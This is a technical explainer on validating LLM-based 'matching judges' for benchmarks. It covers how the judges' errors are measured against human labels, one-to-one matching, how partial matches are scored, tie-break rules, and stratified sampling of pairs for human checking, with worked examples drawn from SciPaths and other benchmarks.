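# Using a language model to decide whether answers match the reference: checking the judge against human labels and choosing how strict it should be

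## What a matching judge does and how its mistakes are counted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. In many benchmarks, the model under test answers in its own words, so scoring requires deciding whether the answer says the same thing as a *reference item*, an answer or component that experts wrote or approved. People can do this for a few hundred answers, but the work starts again with every new model, so benchmark builders often use a second language model, called a *matching judge*. The judge reads a *pair*, which consists of one predicted item from the tested model and one reference item, and decides whether they match. Its mistakes make the benchmark's scores less accurate, so researchers check its decisions against pairs that people have labelled.

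Older scoring rules compare strings. *Exact match* gives credit only when the answer is identical to one of the references. *Token F1* gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives cases where both rules go wrong. On a question about how far sea levels will rise, the answer "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero against the reference "50–140 cm", which is the same range. On a question about a conjecture in complexity theory, the answer "P is not equal to NP" gets a token F1 of 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

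These cases are common. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, human raters considered 55% of the answer pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent. BiDAF, the weakest of three systems that Bulian and colleagues compared, scored 71.6% by exact match and 83.3% by human ratings. Luke, one of the two stronger systems, scored 89.8% and 96.8%. Exact match therefore understated both systems' accuracy and widened the gap between them from 13.5 points to about 18.

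Their remedy was an early form of the matching judge. They defined equivalence as a one-way relation in which an answer passes if it keeps all the important information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. Equivalence also depends on the question, so "secondary school" can stand in for "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked what type of teacher. They then trained BERT, a small language model, on the human ratings. It agreed with people on about 90% of the test pairs, compared with 76% for token F1 (83% with a tuned threshold). They studied only short answers and warned that equivalence between long ones could be harder to determine.

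*SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a matching judge on a much harder kind of answer. SciPaths is a benchmark built from papers in machine learning and natural language processing. The model under test receives a description of one scientific contribution, such as a dataset for training models to follow instructions about images, and must name the earlier contributions that this one needed. Expert researchers wrote the 262 reference lists, typically taking 45 to 60 minutes for each. They applied a necessity test, including an item only if the contribution could not have been realized, in the form its authors claim, without that item.

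A near miss from the paper shows what the judge has to do. A model may answer "asynchronous reinforcement learning" where the needed component is a staleness-aware data-management protocol. In asynchronous training, one part of the system collects data while another part updates the model, so some of the data come from an outdated version of the model and are "stale". The protocol is a specific mechanism for coping with this, and the answer names only the broad setting in which the problem arises. Token F1 gives zero, which seems defensible here. But it would also give zero to an invented paraphrase like "a scheme that tracks how old each training sample is", and an expert might well accept that one. The judge has to tell the two apart. (The near miss is at best a partial match, and partial matches earn nothing in the official SciPaths score.)

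### One answer or a set of answers

When a question has one answer and one reference, the judge's decision is the score for that question, and the benchmark reports the share of answers the judge accepts. SciPaths compares a set of predictions with a set of reference items, so the judge labels every pair, and another rule is needed to turn those labels into a score.

In an invented example, the target contribution is a dataset of spoken medical questions with written answers. The experts list three reference items, and a model makes four predictions. The judge labels all twelve pairs of a prediction and a reference item.

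| Prediction | R1: recordings of patients' questions | R2: a procedure for clinicians to write and check answers | R3: a speech recogniser for medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: clinical question-and-answer data | accept | accept | reject |
| P2: automatic transcription of medical speech | reject | reject | accept |
| P3: a large pretrained language model | reject | reject | reject |
| P4: questions from medical exams | reject | reject | reject |

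P1 is broad enough to fit two reference items, R1 and R2. If the benchmark counted every reference item that fits some prediction, the model would score three out of three, although it named only two useful things. *One-to-one matching* prevents this by counting each prediction and each reference item at most once. P1 is matched with either R1 or R2, and P2 is matched with R3, so there are two matched pairs. *Benchmark precision* is the number of matched pairs divided by the number of predictions, here 2/4. *Benchmark recall* is the number of matched pairs divided by the number of reference items, here 2/3. *Benchmark F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of matched pairs divided by the total number of predictions and reference items, here 4/7, or 0.57. Without one-to-one matching, F1 would be 0.67. The rule also stops a model from getting credit twice by rephrasing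 one good prediction.

Some benchmarks let one prediction match several references. In *BackTrend* (2026), where models predict research topics, the prompt defines recall as the fraction of reference topics that match at least one predicted topic, so one broad prediction can cover several reference topics if the judge accepts each match.

The rule doesn't specify which prediction to pair with which reference item, and the choice can change the score. Suppose P4 were "audio of patients asking questions" and the judge accepted it against R1. A program that works down the list and pairs each prediction with the first free reference item it matches would pair P1 with R1, leave P4 unpaired and count two matched pairs. Pairing P1 with R2 instead frees R1 for P4, which raises the count to three and F1 from 0.57 to 0.86. A *maximum bipartite matching* is the largest collection of accepted pairs in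 which no prediction or reference item appears twice ("bipartite" because links run only between the two groups). One way to find it is to start from any valid pairing and look for chains of moves like this one, in which an unpaired prediction displaces another that can be paired elsewhere. Each chain adds one pair, and when no chain remains, the pairing is as large as possible.

Chamoun and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for a more general problem in which every pair carries a weight and the aim is the greatest total. With weight 1 for an accepted pair and 0 for a rejected one, the greatest total is the largest number of matches. Other benchmarks vary the recipe:

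- *ChJGBench* (2026), on the writing of Chinese legal judgments, has a judge with three labels and a fixed weight for each, so that a partly equivalent pair can earn partial credit.
- *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), on listing all the members of a set, settles for a greedy assignment, which can fall into the trap described above.
- *ListQA* (2026), also on lists of facts, reverses the order. A program first assigns predictions to references by word overlap, and the judge then grades only the assigned pairs, so word overlap still decides what the judge gets to see.

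Benchmark precision and recall describe the model under test, while the judge's own precision and recall describe how well its decisions agree with human labels. The two are especially easy to confuse in SciPaths because it uses Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. Gemini's benchmark precision is 0.162, meaning that roughly one in six of its predictions earned credit, and its precision as a judge is 0.900, measured in a human check on 60 pairs.

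### Counting the judge's mistakes

To measure a judge, people label a sample of pairs without its help, and researchers compare those labels with the judge's. Each pair has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a pair that both the judge and humans call a match, and a true negative is one that both reject. A false positive is a pair that the judge accepts but humans reject, and a false negative is one that the judge rejects but humans call a match.

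*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, contains a real table of this kind. A language model graded GPT-4o's answers with the official answers as references, and people rated the same answers. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results are:

| | Humans: match | Humans: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 612 | 9 | 621 |
| Judge rejects | 108 | 271 | 379 |
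| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge precision | share of accepted pairs that humans call matches | 612 / 621 | 0.986 |
| Judge recall (sensitivity) | share of human-labelled matches that the judge accepts | 612 / 720 | 0.850 |
| Specificity | share of human-labelled non-matches that the judge rejects | 271 / 280 | 0.968 |
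| Judge F1 | harmonic mean of judge precision and recall | 2 × 612 / (621 + 720) | 0.913 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 | 0.850 + 0.968 − 1 | 0.818 |
| Cohen's κ | agreement beyond what chance would give | (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) | 0.738 |

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how much the judge and the humans agree beyond what chance would produce. They agree on 612 + 271 of the 1,000 answers, or 88.3%. If the judge accepted 62.1% of answers at random and the humans independently accepted 72.0%, both would accept 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the answers and both would reject 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, so they would agree on 55.3% by chance. κ is the agreement above this level divided by the largest possible agreement above it. Scott's π is similar but computes the chance level from the average of the two acceptance rates, which gives π = 0.735 here.

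The correction for chance matters because simpler measures can give a useless judge a high score. On these same answers, a judge that accepts everything would agree with humans 72% of the time, with a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84, but its specificity, J and κ would all be 0. J is also convenient because it depends only on how the judge treats matches and non-matches, while precision, F1 and κ also shift with the proportion of matches in the sample.

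No single measure is enough to assess a judge, though. The legal judge has a precision of 0.986, yet its verdicts give GPT-4o an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human ratings. Almost all of its mistakes are false negatives, so they lower the measured accuracy instead of cancelling out. According to *Beyond Case Law*, a typical cause is that the judge may reject an answer that is consistent with the facts but underspecified, while a human rater would accept it.

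When the benchmark scores sets, the judge's error rate on pairs does not translate directly into an error in the benchmark score, because a wrong decision about a pair may not change the score. In the original form of the medical illustration, wrongly rejecting P1 against R1 would change nothing, since P1 could still earn its credit from R2. Wrongly rejecting P2 against R3 would lower the F1 from 0.57 to 0.29. Wrongly accepting P4 against R1 would raise it from 0.57 to 0.86, because P1 could be matched to R2 instead, leaving R1 for P4.

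### How closely judges agree with people

In 2024 the evidence for matching judges was mixed even on trivia. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen judge models and two string rules on answers to 400 trivia questions, each with a list of accepted short answers. Humans agreed with their own majority vote at a Scott's π of 0.96. The best judge reached 0.88, and exact match trailed the humans by 64 points on the hundred-point scale. Plain percentage agreement obscured much of the difference between judges. For example, one smaller model had agreement well above 80% but a π of only 0.59.

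In July 2025 another group of researchers tested newer models as judges, calling the method *answer matching*. They removed the options from questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and had four models answer freely. Two annotators graded about 800 answers from each benchmark against the reference. The researchers kept only the questions that both annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the larger recent judges agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the very small Qwen3-4B came close. On mathematics problems, where a program can verify the answer, judges with a reference reached a π of 0.97, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple-choice scoring.

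Much of the difference came from the reference. Models that graded the same answers without seeing it did clearly worse, and for the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as correct. This is to be expected, because a grader without a reference must more or less solve the problem, while a grader with one often only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

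Later checks on short answers show similar agreement. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares two annotators and a judge on 400 answers and reports a κ of at least 0.93 for each pair. In *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, agreement on 600 answers ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 between the judge and humans, and from 0.91 to 0.99 among the humans.

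These figures can't be assumed to hold for research contributions. The July 2025 filter removed more than half of the questions, and with them the kind of ambiguity that is common in a benchmark like SciPaths. A contribution has no single correct list of prerequisites. When several SciPaths annotators broke down the same contributions, any two of them shared on average 74.1% of the components that either had listed, even after the researchers had matched different wordings of the same component.

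The errors are also harder to catch than those in trivia, where a wrong answer usually names the wrong thing. In the trivia experiment, GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong entity, but only 33.9% of answers that contained just part of what the question required. "Asynchronous reinforcement learning" is much closer to the second kind, and most near misses in SciPaths probably are too. Comparing every prediction with every reference item also creates more chances for error. Five predictions and four reference items make twenty pairs. If four of those are true matches, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 will wrongly accept 0.8 pairs on average from the other sixteen.

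Two bug reports may describe the same fault differently, one by its cause and the other by its symptoms. Similarly, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) notes that code review comments can express similar defects in different ways or leave them implied by the context. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the judge compares reports of flaws in benchmarks and has to decide whether fixing one flaw would also fix the other. This requires some understanding of the system as well as the two texts.

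Agreement tends to be lower on such material. For free-response questions on computer architecture, *QuArch* (2025) reports 89.4% agreement between the judge and the experts' consensus, close to the 90.9% among the experts themselves. In *RubricBench* (2026), where the judge matches items from grading rubrics, agreement with human experts was 0.79. At least one paper, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), reports higher agreement. Its judge matched security findings to known vulnerabilities and agreed with two annotators on 48 of 50 (96%). In both disagreements, the judge rejected a finding that the annotators accepted. Using documented vulnerabilities as references probably helped. The 96% is also plain percentage agreement on a random sample of findings, so obvious non-matches could account for much of it.

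## Deciding what counts as a match

Agreement between a judge and a human means little unless both use the same definition of a match, and "do these two say the same thing?" can be understood in several ways. In an invented example about a piece of software, the reference comment is "the function leaves the database connection open when a query fails", and the prediction is "under heavy load, the service runs out of database connections". The two share a topic and may share a consequence, since connections that stay open eventually use up the supply. They differ in level of detail, because only the reference names the faulty behaviour. They call for the same repair only if the open connections are what exhausts the supply.

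An annotator who compares topics and one who compares repairs will label this pair differently, and neither will be wrong. If the judge then disagrees with one of them, nobody can tell whether it misread the pair or used a different meaning of "same". Its measured precision and recall would mix both kinds of disagreement. The benchmark's builders therefore need to write down the criterion before anyone labels a pair, and give the same text to the annotators and the judge.

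### Criteria in use

In SciPaths, the judge decides whether a prediction and a reference item express the same functional requirement, meaning that they do the same job in making the target contribution possible. This criterion fits the references, because Chamoun and colleagues told the experts who wrote them to describe capabilities, resources and mechanisms, and to leave out details such as "training for three epochs". A prediction can match a reference item that is worded differently, but sharing a topic is not enough, so "asynchronous reinforcement learning" does not match the staleness-aware protocol.

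The criterion doesn't cover why a component is needed. Chamoun and colleagues compared the reasons separately, and only for predictions that already matched. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a reason equivalent to the experts' for 130 of its 173 matched predictions (75%), a partly equivalent reason for 39 and a different one for 4. The much smaller Gemma-4-E4B gave an equivalent reason for 23 of 52 (44%). Requiring an equivalent reason would have removed a quarter of Gemini's matches and more than half of Gemma's.

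*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* uses a repair test to compare flaws reported by BenchGuard, its auditing tool, with flaws that experts had already corrected. A pair also passes if fixing one flaw would make the other irrelevant. The prompt tells the judge to ignore differences in wording, framing, abstraction and level of detail. Ignoring level of detail would lead the judge to accept some near misses in SciPaths, where they may differ from the reference mainly in how detailed they are.

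The repair test is open to interpretation. Suppose the experts' flaw is "the question doesn't say whether to answer with a percentage or a decimal", and the tool reports "the instructions are incomplete" (both invented). Rewriting the instructions in full would fix both, so the pair could count as the same problem. But specifying the number format might leave other gaps in the instructions, so the pair would fail a test that required fixing either flaw to also fix the other. The pair also fits the prompt's definition of a partial match, which is a coarser identification of the same underlying problem.

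A repair test also needs items with one repair each. The experts had revised 17 questions, and the researchers split these revisions into 24 issues, treating two concerns as separate if someone could fix one without fixing the other. SciPaths has a similar difficulty, since its annotators usually agreed on the central components but sometimes disagreed about whether a minor one should be listed separately. When the experts list two components and a model gives one that covers both, the judge may find two partial matches, and rewording the criterion won't turn them into a full match.

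In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used a criterion with several levels to compare individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They based the levels on how scientists in a survey had described overlap between reviews. Each criticism has a target (the part of the paper it concerns), a substance (what is wrong with that part) and some evidence. The table applies the criterion to the criticism "Figure 2 has no error bars".

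| Level | A second criticism at this level | Similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Different target | a complaint about another figure | no |
| Same target, different criticism | Figure 2's colours are hard to tell apart | no |
| Same target and criticism, different evidence | Figure 2 has no error bars, with another sentence of the paper as support | yes |
| All three the same | a close paraphrase | yes |

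Whether the second level counts as a match affects what the study finds. If a shared target were enough, one AI reviewer would cover far more of a human reviewer's points than another human would (64.2% versus 43.8%). If the criticism had to be the same too, the two would cover about the same share (27.1% and 25.8%). These four figures are corrected for the judge's estimated errors. Requiring the same evidence as well would leave almost no matches, since only 0.3% of human–AI pairs reach the top level.

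Some benchmarks use program rules for part of the criterion. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested how well models find bugs in proposed code changes. A model's comment counts as a match without a judge if it names the right file, comes within five lines of the reference bug and reports a compatible type of problem. A comment on the wrong file counts as a false positive. The judge sees only the unclear cases, about 30% of the total. This saves money, but the rules for clear matches are close to "same target", because they don't compare what the two comments say. In the 100 samples with artificially inserted bugs, the median change was only five lines long, so almost any comment of the right type would have passed.

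### Three ways to score a partial match

Whatever the criterion, some pairs will meet only part of it. The benchmark can count these partial matches as non-matches, give them half credit or count them as matches.

In an invented example, the target contribution is a set of satellite images with flooded roads marked. The experts list four reference items, and two models make four predictions each. The table shows only the predictions that fully or partly match a reference item.

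| Reference item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| images of the same places before and after a flood | "satellite images from before and after floods": match | "paired pre-flood and post-flood images": match |
| a road map aligned with the images | "road maps fitted to the image coordinates": match | "road data": partial |
| a rule for when a road counts as flooded | none | "guidelines for annotators": partial |
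| a filter that removes cloudy images | none | none |

With four predictions and four reference items, benchmark precision, recall and F1 are all equal to the credit earned divided by four.

| Credit for a partial match | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| ½ | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |

Model A leads under the first rule, the two tie under the second, and Model B leads under the third, although the answers and the judge's labels do not change.

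SciPaths scores partial matches as non-matches, which stops a model from earning credit with broad headings. But this also means that a partial match such as "road data" scores no better than an irrelevant answer, and that the result depends on where the judge draws the line between partial and full matches. Chamoun and colleagues keep the partial labels for diagnosis but don't count them in the score.

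Half credit uses that information, and Kumar and colleagues give it in the cases that reach their judge. Half credit implies that two vague answers are worth one precise answer, though benchmark builders rarely have evidence for this. It also treats all partial matches alike, whether they lack a minor condition or most of the content.

Counting partial matches as full matches makes sense when a person will follow up on the output. For example, an expert repairing a benchmark may need only a pointer to the right part of the instructions. But it is a lenient measure of whether the model can produce the correct answer, because even with one-to-one matching, a model could score well if all of its predictions were broad.

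When the benchmark uses one-to-one matching, the program has to apply the rule for partial matches before it pairs items. Suppose prediction P1 fully matches R1 and partly matches R2, while P2 partly matches R1. Counting only full matches gives one pair, P1 with R1. If partial matches count fully, pairing P1 with R2 and P2 with R1 gives two. A program that paired the full matches first and then looked for partial ones would find only one pair.

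The ranking changes in real data too. On the 24 issues from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best exact recall of the five models, at 54.2%, compared with 45.8% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. When partial matches also counted, Flash came first with 95.8%, and Opus had 79.2%. Flash reported 114 flaws and Opus 66, so Flash had more chances to come close to each issue, and recall doesn't penalise the extra reports. The paper gives both versions of recall, so readers can see the effect of counting partial matches.

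### The same judge under different scoring rules

The rule for partial matches also changes how good the judge appears. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) had humans grade 330 model answers about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the same answers against the references.

| | Claude: correct | Claude: incomplete | Claude: incorrect | Total |
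|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: correct | 120 | 36 | 18 | 174 |
| Humans: incomplete | 14 | 24 | 25 | 63 |
| Humans: incorrect | 4 | 6 | 83 | 93 |
| Total | 138 | 66 | 126 | 330 |

The paper reports agreement with humans as "soft" and "hard" matches. According to the text, a soft match counts both correct and incomplete answers, and a hard match counts only correct ones. Across the three judge set-ups tested, soft agreement was between 82% and 85%, and hard agreement was between 50% and 69%. Hard agreement seems to be lower because it treats incomplete answers as wrong.

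Claude's soft figure, 277 of 330 (84%), comes from merging "correct" and "incomplete". Its hard figure, 227 of 330 (69%), is the number of answers on which Claude and the humans chose the same one of the three labels. Treating incomplete answers as wrong would instead merge "incomplete" with "incorrect", giving agreement on 258 answers (78%).

Each way of scoring therefore has its own agreement figure:

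| An incomplete answer counts as | Score from human labels | Score from Claude's labels | Relevant agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 52.7% | 41.8% | 78.2% |
| half right | 62.3% | 51.8% | 68.8% (same label of three) |
| right | 71.8% | 61.8% | 83.9% |

The benchmark's main accuracy figures count only correct answers, so the 78% figure applies to them. Claude's labels lower the score by 10 to 11 points under every rule, but its sensitivity falls from 0.82 when incomplete answers count as right to 0.69 when they count as wrong. Specificity barely changes, from 0.89 to 0.88, so Youden's J falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

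The choice of agreement measure can change which judge looks best. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B saw the question, its soft agreement was slightly higher than Claude's (280 answers against 277), but its hard agreement was much lower (179 against 227). Mankour and colleagues chose Claude as their judge.

The middle label was the hardest to reproduce. Claude gave the same label as the humans to 89% of the answers they called incorrect and 69% of those they called correct, but only 38% of those they called incomplete. (Human annotators also disagree about partial matches.)

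Two strong judges can differ much more on what separates a full match from a partial match than on what separates a partial match from a non-match. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired theorems from research papers with statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The judges labelled each pair "exact", "inexact" or "wrong", where "inexact" covers generalisations, special cases and one direction of a two-way statement. When both exact and inexact pairs count as matches, GPT-5.4 accepted 47.7% of about 100,000 candidate pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 60.7%, about 1.3 times GPT-5.4's rate. If only exact pairs counted, the figures would be 4.7% and 31.0%, and DeepSeek's rate would be more than six times GPT-5.4's.

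*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* contains a milder case. Three judges labelled the same 247 pairs. By their respective labels, the tool found 20, 19 and 17 of the 24 issues when only exact matches counted, and 23, 24 and 23 when partial matches counted too.

This gives limited support for counting partial matches. Counts of 23 or 24 out of 24 are steady partly because they have almost no room to vary. A benchmark like SciPaths also needs the less stable distinction between full and partial matches, because it separates a specific mechanism from the general area it belongs to. Merging the labels would lose that distinction, so the benchmark's builders have to define it more carefully.

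### Tie-breaks set the judge's strictness

Even with careful definitions, the judge will be unsure about some pairs, and the prompt's instruction for those pairs can make it more permissive or more strict. In an invented set of 100 pairs, a judge is sure about 80 and correct on all of them, accepting 30 and rejecting 50. It is unsure about the other 20, and humans call 8 of those matches. If the prompt says to accept when in doubt, the judge accepts 50 pairs, with a precision of 38/50 = 0.76 and a recall of 1. If the prompt says to reject when in doubt, it accepts 30, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 30/38 = 0.79.

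BenchGuard's judge has two such instructions, and both favour the higher label. When unsure whether a pair is a full or partial match, it should choose the full match "if the root cause is shared". When unsure between a partial match and no relation, it should choose the partial match. The second instruction may help explain why recall is so high when partial matches are counted.

The researchers hand-checked every exact match counted in their headline recall and found no mistakes, so the first instruction doesn't seem to have inflated it. Because they checked only exact matches, they would have missed any pairs that the judge had wrongly placed in a lower category.

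Without a tie-break, the verdict on doubtful pairs depends on each judge model's own biases. The benchmark's builders haven't chosen these biases, which may change when they replace the judge.

### What the judge is shown

A clear criterion helps little if the judge can't see the details it depends on. The first judge in *TheoremGraph* was Claude Opus 4.8. A mathematician checked ten of the matches it had accepted and found that it had graded five too generously. Opus had labeled all five exact, but the mathematician labeled three wrong and two inexact. Only the three wrong ones are false positives, because the project counts inexact pairs as matches.

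Kurgan and colleagues attribute these errors to compressed evidence. The judge's input included a short summary of each theorem, which left out the conditions and definitions that separate a true match from a near one. The formal Lean statement has a similar problem, because the name of a mathematical type may not reveal everything the type assumes. In one pair, the paper's graphs may contain edges from a point back to itself, while Lean's "SimpleGraph" type forbids them. A mathematician who works with Lean would know this, but the judge's input didn't state it.

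In another of the three, the Lean statement matches the standard form of a known theorem, but the paper prints the theorem with two exponents swapped. Whether this counts as a match depends on whether the judge should compare the Lean statement with the theorem as printed or with what the authors presumably meant.

The researchers replaced Opus with GPT-5.4, which is stricter. On the same ten pairs, GPT-5.4 lowered the three that Opus had wrongly matched from exact to inexact, so they still counted as matches. It also rejected a pair that the expert had called an inexact match. It agreed with the expert on whether six of the ten pairs matched, one fewer than Opus. It agreed on eight of ten new pairs, which covered a wider range of similarity. These samples are too small to show which judge is better, but the three remaining errors suggest that making the judge stricter does little to make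 up for missing information.

An easier improvement is to give the judge the question as well. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same label as the humans for 165 of 330 answers when given only the answer and the reference, and for 179 when also given the question. For SciPaths, the equivalent is the description of the target contribution, since a component's function depends on the contribution it supports.

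### Writing the criterion

A good criterion starts with a question people can answer by imagining a concrete test. The repair test works well for flaws and bugs. For prerequisites, annotators could ask whether a team that had the predicted component would still need the reference item. For criticisms of a paper, they could ask whether both criticisms would lead the authors to make the same change. Annotators asked "Are these semantically equivalent?" would have to invent their own test.

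The researchers next decide which elements a match requires and which don't matter. Listing the required elements separately, as Kim and colleagues do with target, criticism and evidence, lets the judge record how many of them each pair shares. The researchers can then recompute the scores with another cut-off without rerunning the judge. They should still choose the official cut-off before they see the results, because the choice can change which model ranks first.

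Predictions that are broader or narrower than the reference need a separate rule, which depends on the subject. In mathematics, a more general theorem usually contains the special case, so it gives the reader more, but a more general description of a component, such as "asynchronous reinforcement learning", gives the reader less. A narrower prediction should normally pass if it provides everything the reference calls for, as when the reference is "an image encoder aligned with text" and the prediction names one suitable encoder. If it provides only part, as when the reference is "recordings in English and Hindi" and the prediction is "English recordings", it is a partial match.

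When the judge is unsure between two labels, it should choose the one that risks the less harmful mistake. Chamoun and colleagues worry most about false positives, which inflate the scores, so a benchmark like theirs should tell the judge to choose the lower label when in doubt. If a tool looks for possible flaws and its users check each one anyway, there is reason to choose the higher label instead.

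A complete criterion for the invented flood dataset might look like this:

| Part | Text for annotators and judge |
|---|---|
| Question | If a team had the predicted component, would it still need the reference component to build this dataset? If not, label the pair a match. |
| Required elements | The right kind of thing (data, tool or procedure) and the property that the dataset depends on. Ignore wording and any reasons given. |
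| Broader prediction | A partial match if it names the right area but leaves out the required property. |
| Narrower prediction | A match if it names one specific thing that does the whole job. A partial match if it does only part of the job. |
| Tie-break | When unsure between two labels, choose the lower one. |
| Example of a match | "OpenStreetMap roads projected onto the images" for "a road map aligned with the images" |
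| Example of a partial match | "road data" for the same reference item |

The two examples share a reference item and lie close to the line between match and non-match, so they show which difference decides the label. An obvious match and an obvious non-match would give the judge very little guidance. The examples should also come from outside the set of pairs used to check the judge against human labels, so that the judge isn't tested on pairs whose labels it was given.

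## Choosing and labelling the pairs for the human check

Once the criterion is written, researchers have to choose which pairs people should label. Choosing them at random wastes most of the labels when matches are rare. If 5% of pairs are true matches, 60 random pairs contain about three, and most of the other 57 labels only confirm that unrelated answers don't match. With three matches, the judge's measured recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. About one in twenty such samples contains no matches.

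A match rate near 5% is realistic for a benchmark that compares every prediction with every reference item. In SciPaths, dividing a model's benchmark recall by its average number of predictions gives roughly the share of its pairs that received credit. This is 0.246 / 5.18, or 4.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is 0.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, so 60 random pairs from that model would more likely than not contain no match.

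*Stratified sampling* avoids this. The researchers divide all the pairs into groups, called *strata*, and draw a set number from each, taking more than a proportional share where matches or mistakes are likely. Because this changes the mix of pairs, they have to weight each stratum's results by its share of all the pairs to estimate results for the whole benchmark.

### What the four strata reveal

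Chamoun and colleagues drew their pairs from four strata. The table gives an invented prediction for each stratum, paired with the same reference item from the flood dataset, "a road map aligned with the images".

| Stratum | Predicted item | What the human labels show |
|---|---|---|
| Clear matches | "road network registered to the satellite images" | whether the judge misses the obvious |
| Clear non-matches | "a pretrained language model" | whether it accepts the unrelated |
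| Partial matches | "road data" | where it draws the line |
| Judge disagreements | "OpenStreetMap" | which judge is right when the choice matters |

Mistakes on clear matches often point to a fault in the set-up that a more permissive judge would not fix, such as the wrong question in the prompt or a target contribution missing from the input.

Clear non-matches are worth labelling. They are usually by far the largest group, so even a low error rate among them adds many false matches.

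Partial matches show how strict the judge is. In SciPaths, every "road data" that it accepts inflates the score.

Only the pairs on which two judges disagree can distinguish them, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a permissive judge accepts 500 pairs that a strict one rejects, and humans call 150 of those matches. The permissive judge then finds 150 more true matches but also accepts 350 more false ones, and the choice between the two depends on whether the extra true matches outweigh the extra false ones. Mistakes that both judges make can be found only in the other three strata, and two models from the same family may share many of them.

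### The SciPaths sample

The SciPaths sample has 60 pairs from the development set, which contains 50 target contributions and is separate from the test set. The disagreements are between the two candidate judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Flash. Two people independently labelled each pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The researchers then counted partial matches as non-matches, as in the official score.

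After merging, one annotator's labels had an accuracy of 0.900 against the other's, with precision and recall both 0.864. An accuracy of 0.900 means the annotators agreed on 54 of the 60 pairs and disagreed on 6. Precision and recall are equal only if both annotators called the same number of pairs matches, so each must have accepted three pairs that the other rejected. If each accepted *n* pairs in total, then (*n* − 3) / *n* = 0.864, which gives *n* = 22.

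| | Annotator B: match | Annotator B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: match | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Annotator A: no match | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 22 | 38 | 60 |

They would agree on (22/60)² + (38/60)² = 53.6% of the pairs by chance, so Cohen's κ is (0.900 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.785.

The main purpose of stratifying was to include more matches, and the sample contains about 22 instead of three. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample would need about 440 pairs to contain as many.

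The paper doesn't report how many pairs came from each stratum, which limits what we can learn from the 60 labels. A judge that is right on every clear pair and on half of the others would have an accuracy of 75% with 15 pairs from each stratum, but 92% with 25 clear matches, 25 clear non-matches and 5 pairs from each of the other two strata. Human agreement also depends on this mix. If all six disagreements fell among 15 partial matches, the annotators agreed on only 60% of those pairs, despite agreeing on 90% overall.

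The paper also doesn't say how the researchers assigned pairs to strata. Others could repeat the procedure if it relied on the two judges' labels, but if someone read through the pairs and picked some that looked clear, the sample partly reflects that person's opinion.

### Defining the strata

Researchers should define strata by features they can observe for every pair before anyone labels it, such as the judges' outputs or the similarity of the two texts. They can't use the human label, because that is what they are trying to find out. Picking "clear matches" by hand is a weak substitute because it tends to leave out true matches that don't look like matches, which the judge is most likely to miss.

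Two judges with three labels each are enough to define all four strata. The numbers below are for an invented benchmark of 10,000 pairs, of which 500 (5%) are true matches.

| Stratum | Rule | Pairs | True matches among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear matches | both judges say "match" | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| Disagreements | exactly one judge says "match" | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Partial matches | neither says "match", at least one says "partial" | 1,200 | 60 (5%) |
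| Clear non-matches | both judges say "no match" | 8,000 | 20 (0.25%) |

Every pair falls into exactly one stratum, and a program can count the pairs in each. The researchers should publish these counts, because nobody can weight the sample without them. The values in the last column are unknown in practice.

"Clear" here means only that the judges agree. Thirty of the clear matches are false, and 20 of the clear non-matches are actually matches. Splitting further by text similarity might help find these 20, since an answer that both judges wrongly reject may still share some words with its reference.

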